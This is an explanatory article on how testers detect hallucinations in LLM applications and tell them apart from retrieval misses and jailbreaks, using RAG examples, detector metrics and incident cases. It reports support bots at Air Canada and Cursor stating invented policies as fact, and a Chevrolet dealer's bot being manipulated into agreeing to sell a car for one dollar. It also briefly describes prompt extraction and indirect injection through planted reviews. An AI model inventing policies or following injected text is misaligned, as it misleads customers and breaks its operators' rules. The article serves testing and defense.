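# Hallucination in LLM applications: how testers detect it and tell it apart from other failures

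## What a hallucination is and why ordinary software tests miss it

A large language model (LLM) generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Many companies now build LLMs into products such as help desks or search tools for staff. In these applications, a hallucination is a claim in a generated answer that the application's sources do not support or, if the application has no sources, a false claim stated as fact. Hallucinations are hard for testers to detect mainly because the answer usually reads well, and the invented part has the same grammar and tone as the rest.

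Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source text. Researchers in automatic summarization then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, and as models grew more capable, it came to cover factual errors as well.

By definition, a claim must be stated as fact to count as a hallucination. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a public competition in hallucination detection, annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination only when the model presented it as factual. They counted a wrong answer that came with hesitation or an "I don't know" as an error but not a hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has a similar rule, under which hallucinations are only one kind of error.

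### One refund question, from document to answer

Take an online shop with an assistant on its help page. A customer types: "I bought a jacket three weeks ago. Can I still get my money back?" The shop's returns page gives a limit of 30 days from delivery. The model may never have seen that page in training, so the shop uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that searches a document collection and gives the passages found to the model to answer from. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind on the pattern common in industry. It has four stages, and the refund question would go through them like this:

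1. **Chunking.** Before any customer arrives, the application splits the shop's documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the application stores the lists in an index.
2. **Retrieval.** The application converts the customer's question into numbers in the same way and picks the closest passages. Say it finds twenty, among them the refund rule, the exchange rule and some washing instructions for jackets.
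3. **Reranking.** A separate language model compares the twenty passages with the question, sorts them again and passes on the best five.
4. **Generation.** The LLM receives the question together with the five passages, which form its context, and writes: "Yes. You can return the jacket for a full refund within 30 days of delivery."

An error at any of these stages can make the answer wrong. A bad split can separate "30 days" from the heading that shows which goods it applies to. The search can return only the exchange rule, or the reranker can drop the right passage. The model can also have the right passage in its context and still write "90 days". Leung and colleagues distinguish sixteen types of error across the pipeline, but in many of these cases the customer sees the same thing, a fluent answer with the wrong number.

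To find out what happened, a tester needs the trace, the stored record of one request. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, lists the fields a span can hold in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. For the generation step, they include the model requested, the model actually used, the sampling settings, the full prompt and the answer. For the search step, they include the query and the identifier and relevance score of each document found.

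By default, the conventions leave out information that testers need to detect hallucinations. They omit prompts and answers because these are bulky and often contain personal data, and they make the search query and list of documents optional. A team that accepts the defaults will know which model replied and how many tokens (fragments of text) it used, but not what the customer read or which passages the model was given. Document identifiers alone are a weak record, because someone may later edit the returns page. The trace should keep the text of each passage, or at least its version.

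### Faithful answers and true answers

Testers break an answer into claims, each a single statement that a person can judge on its own, because an answer can be partly supported and partly not. In "You have 30 days, and we will send you a free return label", the returns page supports one statement but may not support the other. The claims must keep any hedges in the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a detector that drops the "likely" will grade a claim the model never made.

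Faithfulness is whether the context supports the answer, meaning that every claim in the answer must be true if the context is true. Factuality is whether the answer is true in the world, whatever the context contains. An answer can have either property without the other. Suppose the shop really does allow 30 days, pays refunds to the customer's original card and charges for return labels.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
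|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | The context gives 30 days. Answer: "You have 30 days." | The context is an old page that still gives 60 days. Answer: "You have 60 days." |
| **The context does not support it** | The context has nothing about payment. Answer: "The money goes back to your card." | The context has nothing about labels. Answer: "We will send you a free return label." |

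The 60-day answer is wrong and may cost the shop money, but it is not a hallucination, because it is faithful to the page. The model did what its designers wanted, and the fix is to correct the page. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) present TRIVIA+, a benchmark of RAG answers. They instruct annotators to mark such a claim "Supported" even when well-known facts show that it is wrong. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the documents from their error types. A faithfulness test will pass the 60-day answer, so the shop needs a separate check on the documents.

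Unsupported claims come in two forms. A contradicted claim ("intrinsic" in the research literature) conflicts with the context, as when the page gives 30 days and the answer gives 90. An unmentioned claim ("extrinsic") is one that the context neither supports nor contradicts, like the free label. Either kind can be true or false. For example, if the context is the outdated 60-day page and the model writes "30 days" from memory, the claim is contradicted but correct.

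Chen and colleagues label every sentence, then give the whole answer the most severe label that any sentence received. In their worked example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gets the date and the battle's importance right but adds a casualty figure that is not in the source text, so the entire answer is labeled unfaithful. Under this rule, a long answer has more chances to fail than a short one.

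### Is a true but unmentioned claim a hallucination?

The answer about the customer's card is true, but the context contains nothing about it. Researchers have disagreed about such claims for years. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported no consensus on whether a summary may contain them, and favored allowing them when they improve the summary. In *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung found that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true, and that some of it gave readers useful background. Both papers still called this content hallucination, but denied that all of it was bad.

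Chen and colleagues take the strict view. In one of their examples, an article quotes a man named Docter about a Pixar film, and the answer adds that he is Pixar's chief creative officer. The article does not give his job title, so the label is "Not Mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. The guidelines forbid annotators to verify claims about specific people, dates or events online. (They may look up general terms and concepts, so even the strict view allows some outside knowledge.) The refund case shows the reason for this strictness. If the sentence about the card came from the model's memory, no document supports it, so when the shop changes its payment provider, nobody will know that the answer needs correcting.

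Others also require that a claim lack outside support. Leung and colleagues define fabricated content as information that neither the retrieved passages nor external evidence supports. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, do the same for summaries and put claims that need outside knowledge into a separate class, "Out-Dependent". Their example is a summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles, where the source article mentions only his six green jackets. A reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call the claim supported, while another reader would not. Ding and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for never telling annotators how much outside knowledge they could use, which made the labels depend partly on who did the labelling.

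The choice greatly affects the measured hallucination rate. Of Ding and colleagues' 2,044 summary sentences, about 15% were unfaithful by their definition and another 9% were Out-Dependent, so the rate is about 15% or 24% depending on whether Out-Dependent sentences count as hallucinations. Many test reports do not mention which rule they used.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the two rules formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Here, R is the reference text, c is a claim in the answer, and R ⊨ c means "R entails c".

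- **Faithfulness rule:** the answer is hallucinated if it contains any c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- **Factual-correctness rule:** the answer is hallucinated if it contains any c that R contradicts (R ⊨ not-c), or any specific factual c that is untrue.

The rules give the same verdict on a bare correct answer, on a wrong answer, and on a correct answer with a false detail added. They give different verdicts on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers collected 900 answers from three small open models to questions from public datasets and had people label them for factual correctness. They then gave the answers to seven LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's answers. The judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers from one model, Llama-3-8B, when its prompt was based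 on faithfulness, and 20 when its prompt was based on factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 27 and 17 of the same answers with the same two prompts, so judges also differ in how they apply the same instruction.

Those 110 flags were mistakes only because the target was factual correctness. The references were short answer keys, sometimes little more than a name, and nobody wrote them to be complete. A returns policy, by contrast, is supposed to contain everything the shop promises. What counts as a hallucination seems to depend mainly on whether the sources are meant to be complete. When they are meant to be the whole authority, as in a RAG assistant for refunds, medical guidelines or contracts, a claim they don't mention should count as a hallucination even if it turns out to be true. When the application answers general questions without sources, or with a thin reference,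 only false claims should count. Valjakka and colleagues make much the same distinction.

Liu and colleagues advise developers to write down what the application's reference is and which source takes priority in a conflict. The refund shop might write that its current policy pages are the reference, that they override anything in the model's memory, and that the newer page takes priority if two pages conflict. It also helps to count separately any true claims that the documents don't mention, because the fix is often to add a sentence to the documents.

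### The test oracle problem

Every software test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the test has passed. For most software, the oracle is a known value. A function that adds 20% tax to 100 should return 120, so the test compares the function's output with 120.

An ordinary test suite passes the refund assistant even when it answers "90 days", because the request succeeds and the reply arrives on time, in valid format, with every required field filled in. Monitoring also misses the wrong answer, because OpenTelemetry's error field applies only when the operation itself ends in an error, such as a timeout or a server failure.

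Comparing the text with a stored answer does not solve the problem. An exact comparison would accept at most one of "You have 30 days from delivery" and "Yes, you are still inside the return window", even though both are correct. A looser test, such as searching for the number 30, would pass "You can return it within 30 days if you kept the original box", even though the requirement to keep the box is made up.

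The same question can also produce different answers on different runs, because the model normally picks each fragment by a weighted random draw. A request can include a fixed seed for the draw, but this only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's description of the field. One pass is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to ask the question many times and report a rate.

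Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, a column for *IEEE Computer*, argues that human labellers may not agree on what a correct LLM answer looks like because outputs are open-ended, one input can have several valid responses, and LLMs are highly sensitive to context and non-deterministic. Failures can also be rare and subtle, and Terragni estimates that real confidence often takes tests on millions of inputs, far more than a team can afford to label. On a smaller scale, people can serve as a usable test oracle. In work by Valjakka and colleagues, two of the annotators independently labelled the same 300 answers and reached an agreement of 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, those answers were to short factual questions, and people still had to read each one.

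Terragni raises a further difficulty, which is what to do after a test fails. In classical software a failing test leads to a place in the code. With an LLM the cause may lie in the prompt, in the software around the model, or in billions of parameters that the tester cannot inspect. It may also be a different sort of failure that happens to produce the same wrong sentence:

- A **retrieval miss** is a failure in which the passage needed for the answer exists but never reaches the model.
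- A **jailbreak** is a failure in which a user's input makes the application break its own rules.
- **Drift** is a change in an application's behaviour over time that comes from a change in its model, servers, prompts, documents or users.

These can overlap with hallucination. Leung and colleagues note that when the search misses a relevant passage, the model may make something up, and the answer then has two faults that need separate fixes.

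### How to score a detector

Since nobody can read every answer, teams rely on a detector, meaning any automatic method that marks an answer or claim as hallucinated. Detectors make mistakes too, so a team has to test the detector on answers that people have already labelled. Valjakka and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, grading Llama-3-8B's 300 answers with the factual-correctness prompt, work out to these counts:

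| | People: hallucinated | People: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flagged it** | 121 | 20 |
| **Judge did not flag it** | 13 | 146 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated (121 of 141, or 86%). *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags (121 of 134, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that it does not flag (146 of 166, or 88%). *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.88 here. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

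No single measure is enough. With the faithfulness prompt the same judge missed only one hallucinated answer in 134, a recall of 99%, but its specificity was 34%: it flagged two of every three sound answers. F1 fell only to 0.71, because the formula takes no account of the sound answers that a detector correctly leaves alone. (For comparison, no detector that Chen and colleagues tried reached 0.7 on naturally occurring RAG hallucinations.)

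Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are. People marked 45% of the answers in this sample as hallucinated, far more than most teams would tolerate. If the true rate in live use were 1%, and recall and specificity stayed the same, then among 1,000 answers the judge would catch about 9 of the 10 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag about 119 of the 990 sound ones. Precision would drop from 86% to 7%, even though the judge hadn't changed. A team that wants to know how many of its alerts will be real has to measure precision on its own traffic.

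## Hallucination or jailbreak: Air Canada's refund answer and the one-dollar car

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer because the airline's website chatbot had described a refund rule that did not exist. Two months earlier, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had "agreed" to sell a new car for one dollar. Neither company had approved what its chatbot said. But Air Canada's customer had asked an ordinary question, while the dealer's visitor was trying to make the chatbot misbehave, so the two failures need different tests and fixes.

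### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, but the policy on that page did not cover requests made after the trip.

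Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, both at the full fare, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, in which a seller fails to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and a customer reasonably relies on them and loses money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered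 the bot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it. The link did not change his decision, because he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Moffatt had asked for $880, but Rivers added taxes and charges to the bereavement fare before subtracting it from the price paid.

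### What a trace would have to show

The tribunal did not need to know how the bot had produced the sentence, and Air Canada did not explain it. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* later quoted an airline spokesperson as saying that the bot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. That is consistent with the date of Moffatt's chat, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, raises the same possibility. The bot may have matched keywords to stored replies. If so, somebody had probably written a wrong script or failed to update an old one.

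The reply also reads a little like stored text, because it gives a precise deadline and mentions a real refund form. This is weak evidence, since an LLM with the airline's help pages in its context could have written the same thing.

Even so, people regularly cite the case as an LLM failure. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its list for LLM applications includes the entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which gives Air Canada as its first example. If the airline's account is right, the case did not involve an LLM.

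Suppose, though, that a tester had the trace. Each of these findings would lead to a different repair:

| What the trace shows | What went wrong | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword rule and a stored reply, with no call to a model | Somebody wrote a wrong script or kept an old one | The script |
| A model, and a passage that allows claims within 90 days | The answer is faithful to a wrong document | The document |
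| A model, and a passage with the correct rule | Hallucination (a contradicted claim) | The model or its prompt |
| A model, and no passage about claims after travel | Hallucination (an unmentioned claim), perhaps after a retrieval miss | The search, and the bot's instructions on when to abstain |
| Earlier messages that push the bot towards the answer | Jailbreak | The limits on what the bot may promise |

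To choose a row, the tester would need the whole conversation, the name and version of the model or keyword rule, the company's instructions to the bot, and the text of every retrieved passage as of 11 November 2022. The public record has only part of one reply. Air Canada also gave the tribunal a screenshot of part of a bereavement page, but Rivers had to infer that it was the page behind the link, and his decision gives no date for it. Nothing in the decision suggests that Moffatt manipulated the bot, so the last row is unlikely. The other four remain possible, and the first seems the most probable.

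### The one-dollar car

The dealer was Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealer's bot was a product of the company Fullpath, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, a programmer named White noticed that the bot ran on ChatGPT and asked it for some Python code to see how general it was. The bot wrote the code. White's screenshots spread, and other people began to play with the bot. One of them got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. The bot wrote, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies."

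The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* page lists the incident with the date 18 December 2023 and attributes the reply to a prompt that the user had crafted for the purpose. The dealer did not honour the offer. The Autopian's headline *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, which refers to a single weekend, suggests that many other people besides White and the Tahoe buyer also tried to hack the chatbot.

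A hallucination detector might well have flagged the one-dollar reply, since no price list would support it. But that label would have misled engineers into looking for a bad search or a faulty memory. A user had supplied the price for the Tahoe, and the bot had agreed to it.

### Three questions that separate the two

The contrast between these cases suggests a test that a team can apply to any bad answer:

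1. Who caused the failure?
2. Which rule did the answer break?
3. Does the failure persist when somebody puts the same need as an ordinary question?

Testers can usually answer the first question from the user's messages in the trace. Moffatt, as the tribunal describes it, asked for information, while the Tahoe buyer tried to change how the bot behaved. Testers should judge a message by what it does, not by what the person intended, because they can't see intentions and a customer can accidentally make a bot depart from its instructions, for example by pasting in a long email that contains commands.

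For the second question, a hallucination breaks the rule that a bot should state as fact only what its sources support, while a jailbreak breaks a rule about conduct, such as "never agree a price" or "discuss only our cars". The jailbreak label applies only if the team has written such conduct rules down, as the Python code the bot wrote for White shows. White asked for the code directly and it may have worked, so perhaps nothing in the reply was false. If the dealer had told its bot to discuss only cars, the bot broke that rule. If nobody had given it that rule, the failure was in the design, and neither label fits.

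The third question is the most useful because a team can answer it by experiment. The tester opens a fresh session and types an ordinary version of the prompt: "How much is a 2024 Tahoe?" for the dealer's bot, or "Can I apply for the bereavement fare after my trip?" for Air Canada's. If the dealer's bot gives the right price every time, the one-dollar deal depended on the manipulation and was a jailbreak. If Air Canada's bot still offers refunds after travel, no manipulation was needed, and the tester can then check whether the sources support the answer.

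One correct reply isn't enough evidence, because answers vary between runs. If a bot gives the false answer 5% of the time, the chance of 20 correct replies in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a tester who stops there will often miss the fault. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. It helps to run the original conversation and the plain question the same number of times, using the same model version, instructions and documents, and compare their failure rates. If the company has changed any of these since the incident, correct replies may only mean that the fault has since gone.

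Leading questions are harder to classify. A customer might type "I have 90 days to claim after my flight, right?", and the bot might agree. The user has supplied the false claim, much as the Tahoe buyer supplied the price. But honest customers often ask questions like this, and the bot should correct them, so it makes sense to put such questions in the ordinary test set and count a false "yes" as a hallucination.

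### False answers to ordinary questions: Cursor and Google

A support bot at Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, provides a clearer example of hallucination than Air Canada's. In April 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Cursor users were being logged out whenever they switched devices. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and there was no such policy. Some users cancelled their subscriptions.

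Cursor's own statement, reproduced in CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, provides most of the kinds of detail missing from the Air Canada record. The company called the email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. It said it had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. Co-founder Michael Truell blamed a hallucination and a bug in session management, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

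The users asked an ordinary question, and the bot answered with a rule that Cursor had never made. Cursor did not publish a trace, so the bot could have taken the rule from a draft or a badly worded help page, but given the company's account, by far the most likely explanation is that the bot made it up.

The episode also suggests a kind of test question. Users asked why something was happening, and the bot gave a reason even though the company had not yet diagnosed the fault behind it. A tester can ask a bot to explain behaviour that its documents don't cover. The bot should abstain, and perhaps offer to pass the question to a person.

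In 2026 a German court applied something close to a faithfulness check to a false AI answer. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the judgment of 28 May, in which a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. According to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*, the court found that the supposed connections appeared in none of the sources the summary linked to, and that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable firms.

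That finding mattered legally because German law had long protected search engines on the grounds that they only point to other people's pages. According to PPC Land's summary of the written reasons, the court denied Google this protection because the overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and the victims would otherwise have no remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that people "can dig deeper and verify", but The Decoder (2026) notes that the court had already dismissed this argument, much as the Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's point about the link. The injunction is provisional, and in mid-June Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

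The Munich record is more useful to a tester than Moffatt's because it includes the sources as well as the answer. It is still not a trace, because the links under a summary may not include everything the model was given.

### Answers that are both, and false answers that pass

A jailbroken answer can also contain a hallucination. The dealer's bot called its one-dollar deal "a legally binding offer", a legal claim that probably no document at the dealership would support. A user may also talk a bot into "revealing" its confidential instructions and receive text that the model has made up. A security tester who reports this as a leak has found a real weakness, since the bot should have refused, but has overstated the damage. The tester has to compare the text with the actual instructions to know whether they leaked. When an answer fails in both ways, the team should record two faults, because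 fixing one may not fix the other.

Planted text causes the opposite problem, a false answer that passes a hallucination test. Real Python, a site for programmers, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types the hostile instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides them in a web page or document that the application will read. The planted text need not contain instructions. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes state-backed campaigns and commercial content farms that try to shape what LLMs present as fact.

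If the refund shop's assistant also searched customer reviews, someone could post a review claiming that the shop now accepts returns for a year. The assistant could then retrieve the review and tell the next customer that they have a year. Like the 60-day answer from the shop's old page, this answer would be false but faithful, so it would not be a hallucination. The third question also fails here, because the customer asked in good faith and everyone who asks the same thing will get the same false answer. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, notes that an injection in a RAG application's document collection affects every later conversation that draws on it. The tester therefore has to read the retrieved passages and check who was able to write them before calling a persistent false answer a hallucination.

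### How OWASP separates the categories

OWASP's list for LLM applications has separate entries for prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection is input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and the 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as one form of it. For misinformation, the 2025 entry describes a company that loses a lawsuit over its medical chatbot's bad advice, and makes clear that no attacker was involved. (An attacker can still profit from a hallucination, for instance by publishing malicious software under a package name that models tend to invent.)

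Misinformation is a wider category than hallucination. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition of misinformation, which covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a decision. An answer copied from an outdated returns page would count as misinformation. The category describes the effect on the user, so a team that files a bad answer under "misinformation" still has to find the cause.

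The latest edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August, compares security practitioners' opinions with a record of actual incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for the rest. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh in the final list.

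OWASP attributes the low number of reported prompt injection incidents to teams working hard to prevent them, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but incident counts alone can't confirm it, because the number would also be low if prompt injection were a rarer problem. Misinformation counts also miss cases, since a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

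OWASP's AI Testing Guide also covers the two failures separately. The guide's published file list has separate tests for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and hallucinations. Its first version came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. *What do you mean by AI testing...?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, makes the same division, as does the starter kit for testers from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

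Testers check for hallucinations by asking ordinary questions and comparing the answers with the source documents. To test for jailbreaks, they use hostile inputs and check the replies against a list of things the application must never do, which is often easier. A program can look for an agreed price in a reply without knowing what the car costs. Testers should report the two failure rates separately, both for test suites and for live traffic. If the Chevrolet dealer had measured its bot's hallucination rate over the weekend of the 3,000 attempts, the result would have depended mostly on how many pranksters used it.

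## Hallucination or retrieval miss: 832 wrong answers traced through a pipeline

Suppose nobody is trying to manipulate the refund shop's assistant, the returns page is correct, and the assistant still tells a customer that they have 90 days. The customer sees the same answer whether or not the page reached the model. The shop has to fix its search if the model never received the page, but if the model had it, the shop has to fix the prompt or change the model.

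Leung and colleagues, at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, tried to trace each of 832 wrong answers from a RAG pipeline to the stage where it went wrong. They concluded that fabrication was relatively rare. Their method is worth copying, but their conclusion depends heavily on what they counted as fabrication.

### Sixteen ways to get a wrong answer

The pipeline had the same four stages as the refund example: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. The researchers gave it 3,108 English questions from DragonBall, a public dataset of documents on finance, law and medicine. The pipeline cut the documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each question, it retrieved eight chunks, kept the best five and passed them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a prompt to answer from the context and say "I don't know!" instead of making something up. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and marked 832 (27%)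 as wrong. The researchers read 406 of these and agreed that 377 were wrong.

Llama-3-8B is small and much less capable than the models most companies would use now, so the counts are a worked example rather than a forecast for a current product. In the table, "after" means after a repair described below.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 | 0 |
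| | Underchunking | Chunks are so large that they mix topics | 32 | 10 |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a fact from the words that show what it is about | 207 | 78 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the relevant chunks | 229 | 122 |
| | Low relevance | The chunks are only loosely related to the question | 33 | 8 |
| | Semantic drift | The chunks match the question's keywords but not its meaning | 0 | 0 |
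| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a chunk that the answer needs | 53 | 28 |
| | Low precision | The reranker promotes irrelevant chunks | 6 | 0 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers wrongly when it should decline | 6 | 5 |
| | Fabricated content | The model adds information that has no support in the chunks or elsewhere | 34 | 53 |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its training instead of the chunks | 4 | 0 |
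| | Incomplete answer | The answer is correct but lacks key details | 17 | 26 |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misuses or misstates the chunks | 178 | 164 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but does not address the question | 14 | 8 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The model gets the order of events wrong | 3 | 13 |
| | Numerical error | The model gets a calculation or quantity wrong | 16 | 19 |

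Context mismatch, missed retrieval and low recall can all keep a needed passage from reaching the model, and together they make up 489 of the 832 errors, or 59%.

The paper's example of a missed retrieval is a question about large-scale financing by Vanguard Media Group in 2019 and Energex Corp. in 2021. All the top-ranked chunks were about only one of the companies. The answer listed Vanguard's $200 million purchase of a film studio as financing. The correct answer was that Vanguard had raised $100 million and that Energex had also carried out large-scale financing.

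The example of fabricated content is a response to a request to summarise a patient's past medical history from hospital records. The model wrote that the patient, K. Mendoza, had a history of Parkinson's disease, with tremors and poor balance. The correct answer was that Mendoza had been generally healthy before the current symptoms, and the context contained no history of Parkinson's.

The Mendoza answer is clearly a hallucination. The Vanguard answer may be one too, since buying a studio is not raising money. But Leung and colleagues assign each answer to the earliest stage that went wrong, so they count the Vanguard answer only as a retrieval error.

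### Working backwards to the stage

To assign a stage automatically, the researchers first need to know which chunks contain the answer. They give GPT-4o-mini the question, the correct answer and every chunk of the right document, and ask which chunks are necessary. They repeat this ten times and keep the chunks that it picks more than eight times. The rule then starts from the end of the pipeline:

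1. **Generation.** If more than half of the needed chunks reached the model, the error belongs to generation. The same applies if no chunk qualifies as needed, because the documents then probably contain no answer and the model should have abstained.
2. **Reranking.** Otherwise, if the search found a needed chunk and the reranker dropped it, the error belongs to reranking.
3. **Chunking.** Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and looks for each one in the needed chunks. If fewer than 80% of the concepts appear, the error belongs to chunking.
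4. **Retrieval.** Whatever remains belongs to retrieval.

Suppose one chunk holds the 30-day rule that the "90 days" answer got wrong. If that chunk was among the five the model received, the error is in generation. If it was among the eight retrieved but not the final five, the reranker dropped it. If the search never found it, the cause depends on the chunk's wording. A chunk that reads only "within 30 days of delivery", cut off from its heading about refunds on clothing, points to bad chunking. A chunk that mentions jackets and refunds but was still missed points to retrieval.

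The "more than half" threshold strongly affects whether an error is assigned to retrieval or generation. If a question needs three chunks and gets two, the missing one might hold the fact that the answer got wrong, yet the rule would still assign the error to generation. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence of checks in a tool for comparing RAG configurations, but it checks retrieval before generation and requires 70% of the needed evidence. Its rule would assign the same error to retrieval, because only two thirds of the evidence is in the context. Both teams chose their thresholds by seeing what worked on their own data.

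The rule and the human annotators chose the same stage for 57.8% of the 377 confirmed errors, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.41, where 0 is chance. In the most common disagreement, which covered 40 answers, the annotators chose retrieval and the rule chose generation. The annotators agreed with 62 of the 122 answers that the rule assigned to generation, so a team that acted on a single "generation" label would be right about half the time.

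To label the error type, GPT-4o-mini votes ten times among the types for the chosen stage, and the most common vote is used. This matched people's labels only 40.3% of the time. The alternatives did worse. One prompt offering all sixteen types matched people on 41.1% of stages and 31.1% of types. Working forwards from chunking matched them on 47.5% of stages and 36.3% of types, and never correctly identified a chunking error. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably do better.

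### What the repair fixed

Rough labels can still be useful in aggregate. Because context mismatch and missed retrieval were so common, Leung and colleagues began splitting documents between sentences instead of at a fixed length, keeping the chunks about the same size. They also retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Many engineers would also have tried these changes without any labels.

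Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and fabricated content rose from 34 to 53, but the model didn't necessarily get worse. Each answer has only one stage label, so a retrieval error can hide a generation error. When the search works, the model gets the right passage but sometimes still gives a wrong answer, which then counts as a generation error.

An expert using Tian and colleagues' tool saw failures shift between stages in a similar way. Removing the overlap between chunks helped the search find more of the evidence, but the ranking step then left more of it out of the final context, and accuracy hardly changed.

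Longer contexts can also make answers worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) compared retrieving three and five chunks on 500 questions. With five chunks, the search found the right source for 83% of questions, up from 78%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 48% to 37%. The generator was a small, old model with a 512-token limit, so the effect is probably much weaker in current models, but it is a reason to measure the search and the answers separately.

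### Is hallucination really rare?

Fabricated content accounts for 34 of the 832 errors, or 4%. Leung and colleagues contrast this with the attention that hallucination gets in research and public debate. But they count an error as fabrication only if the documents contain an answer to the question, the added information has no support inside or outside the documents, and the error did not start at an earlier stage.

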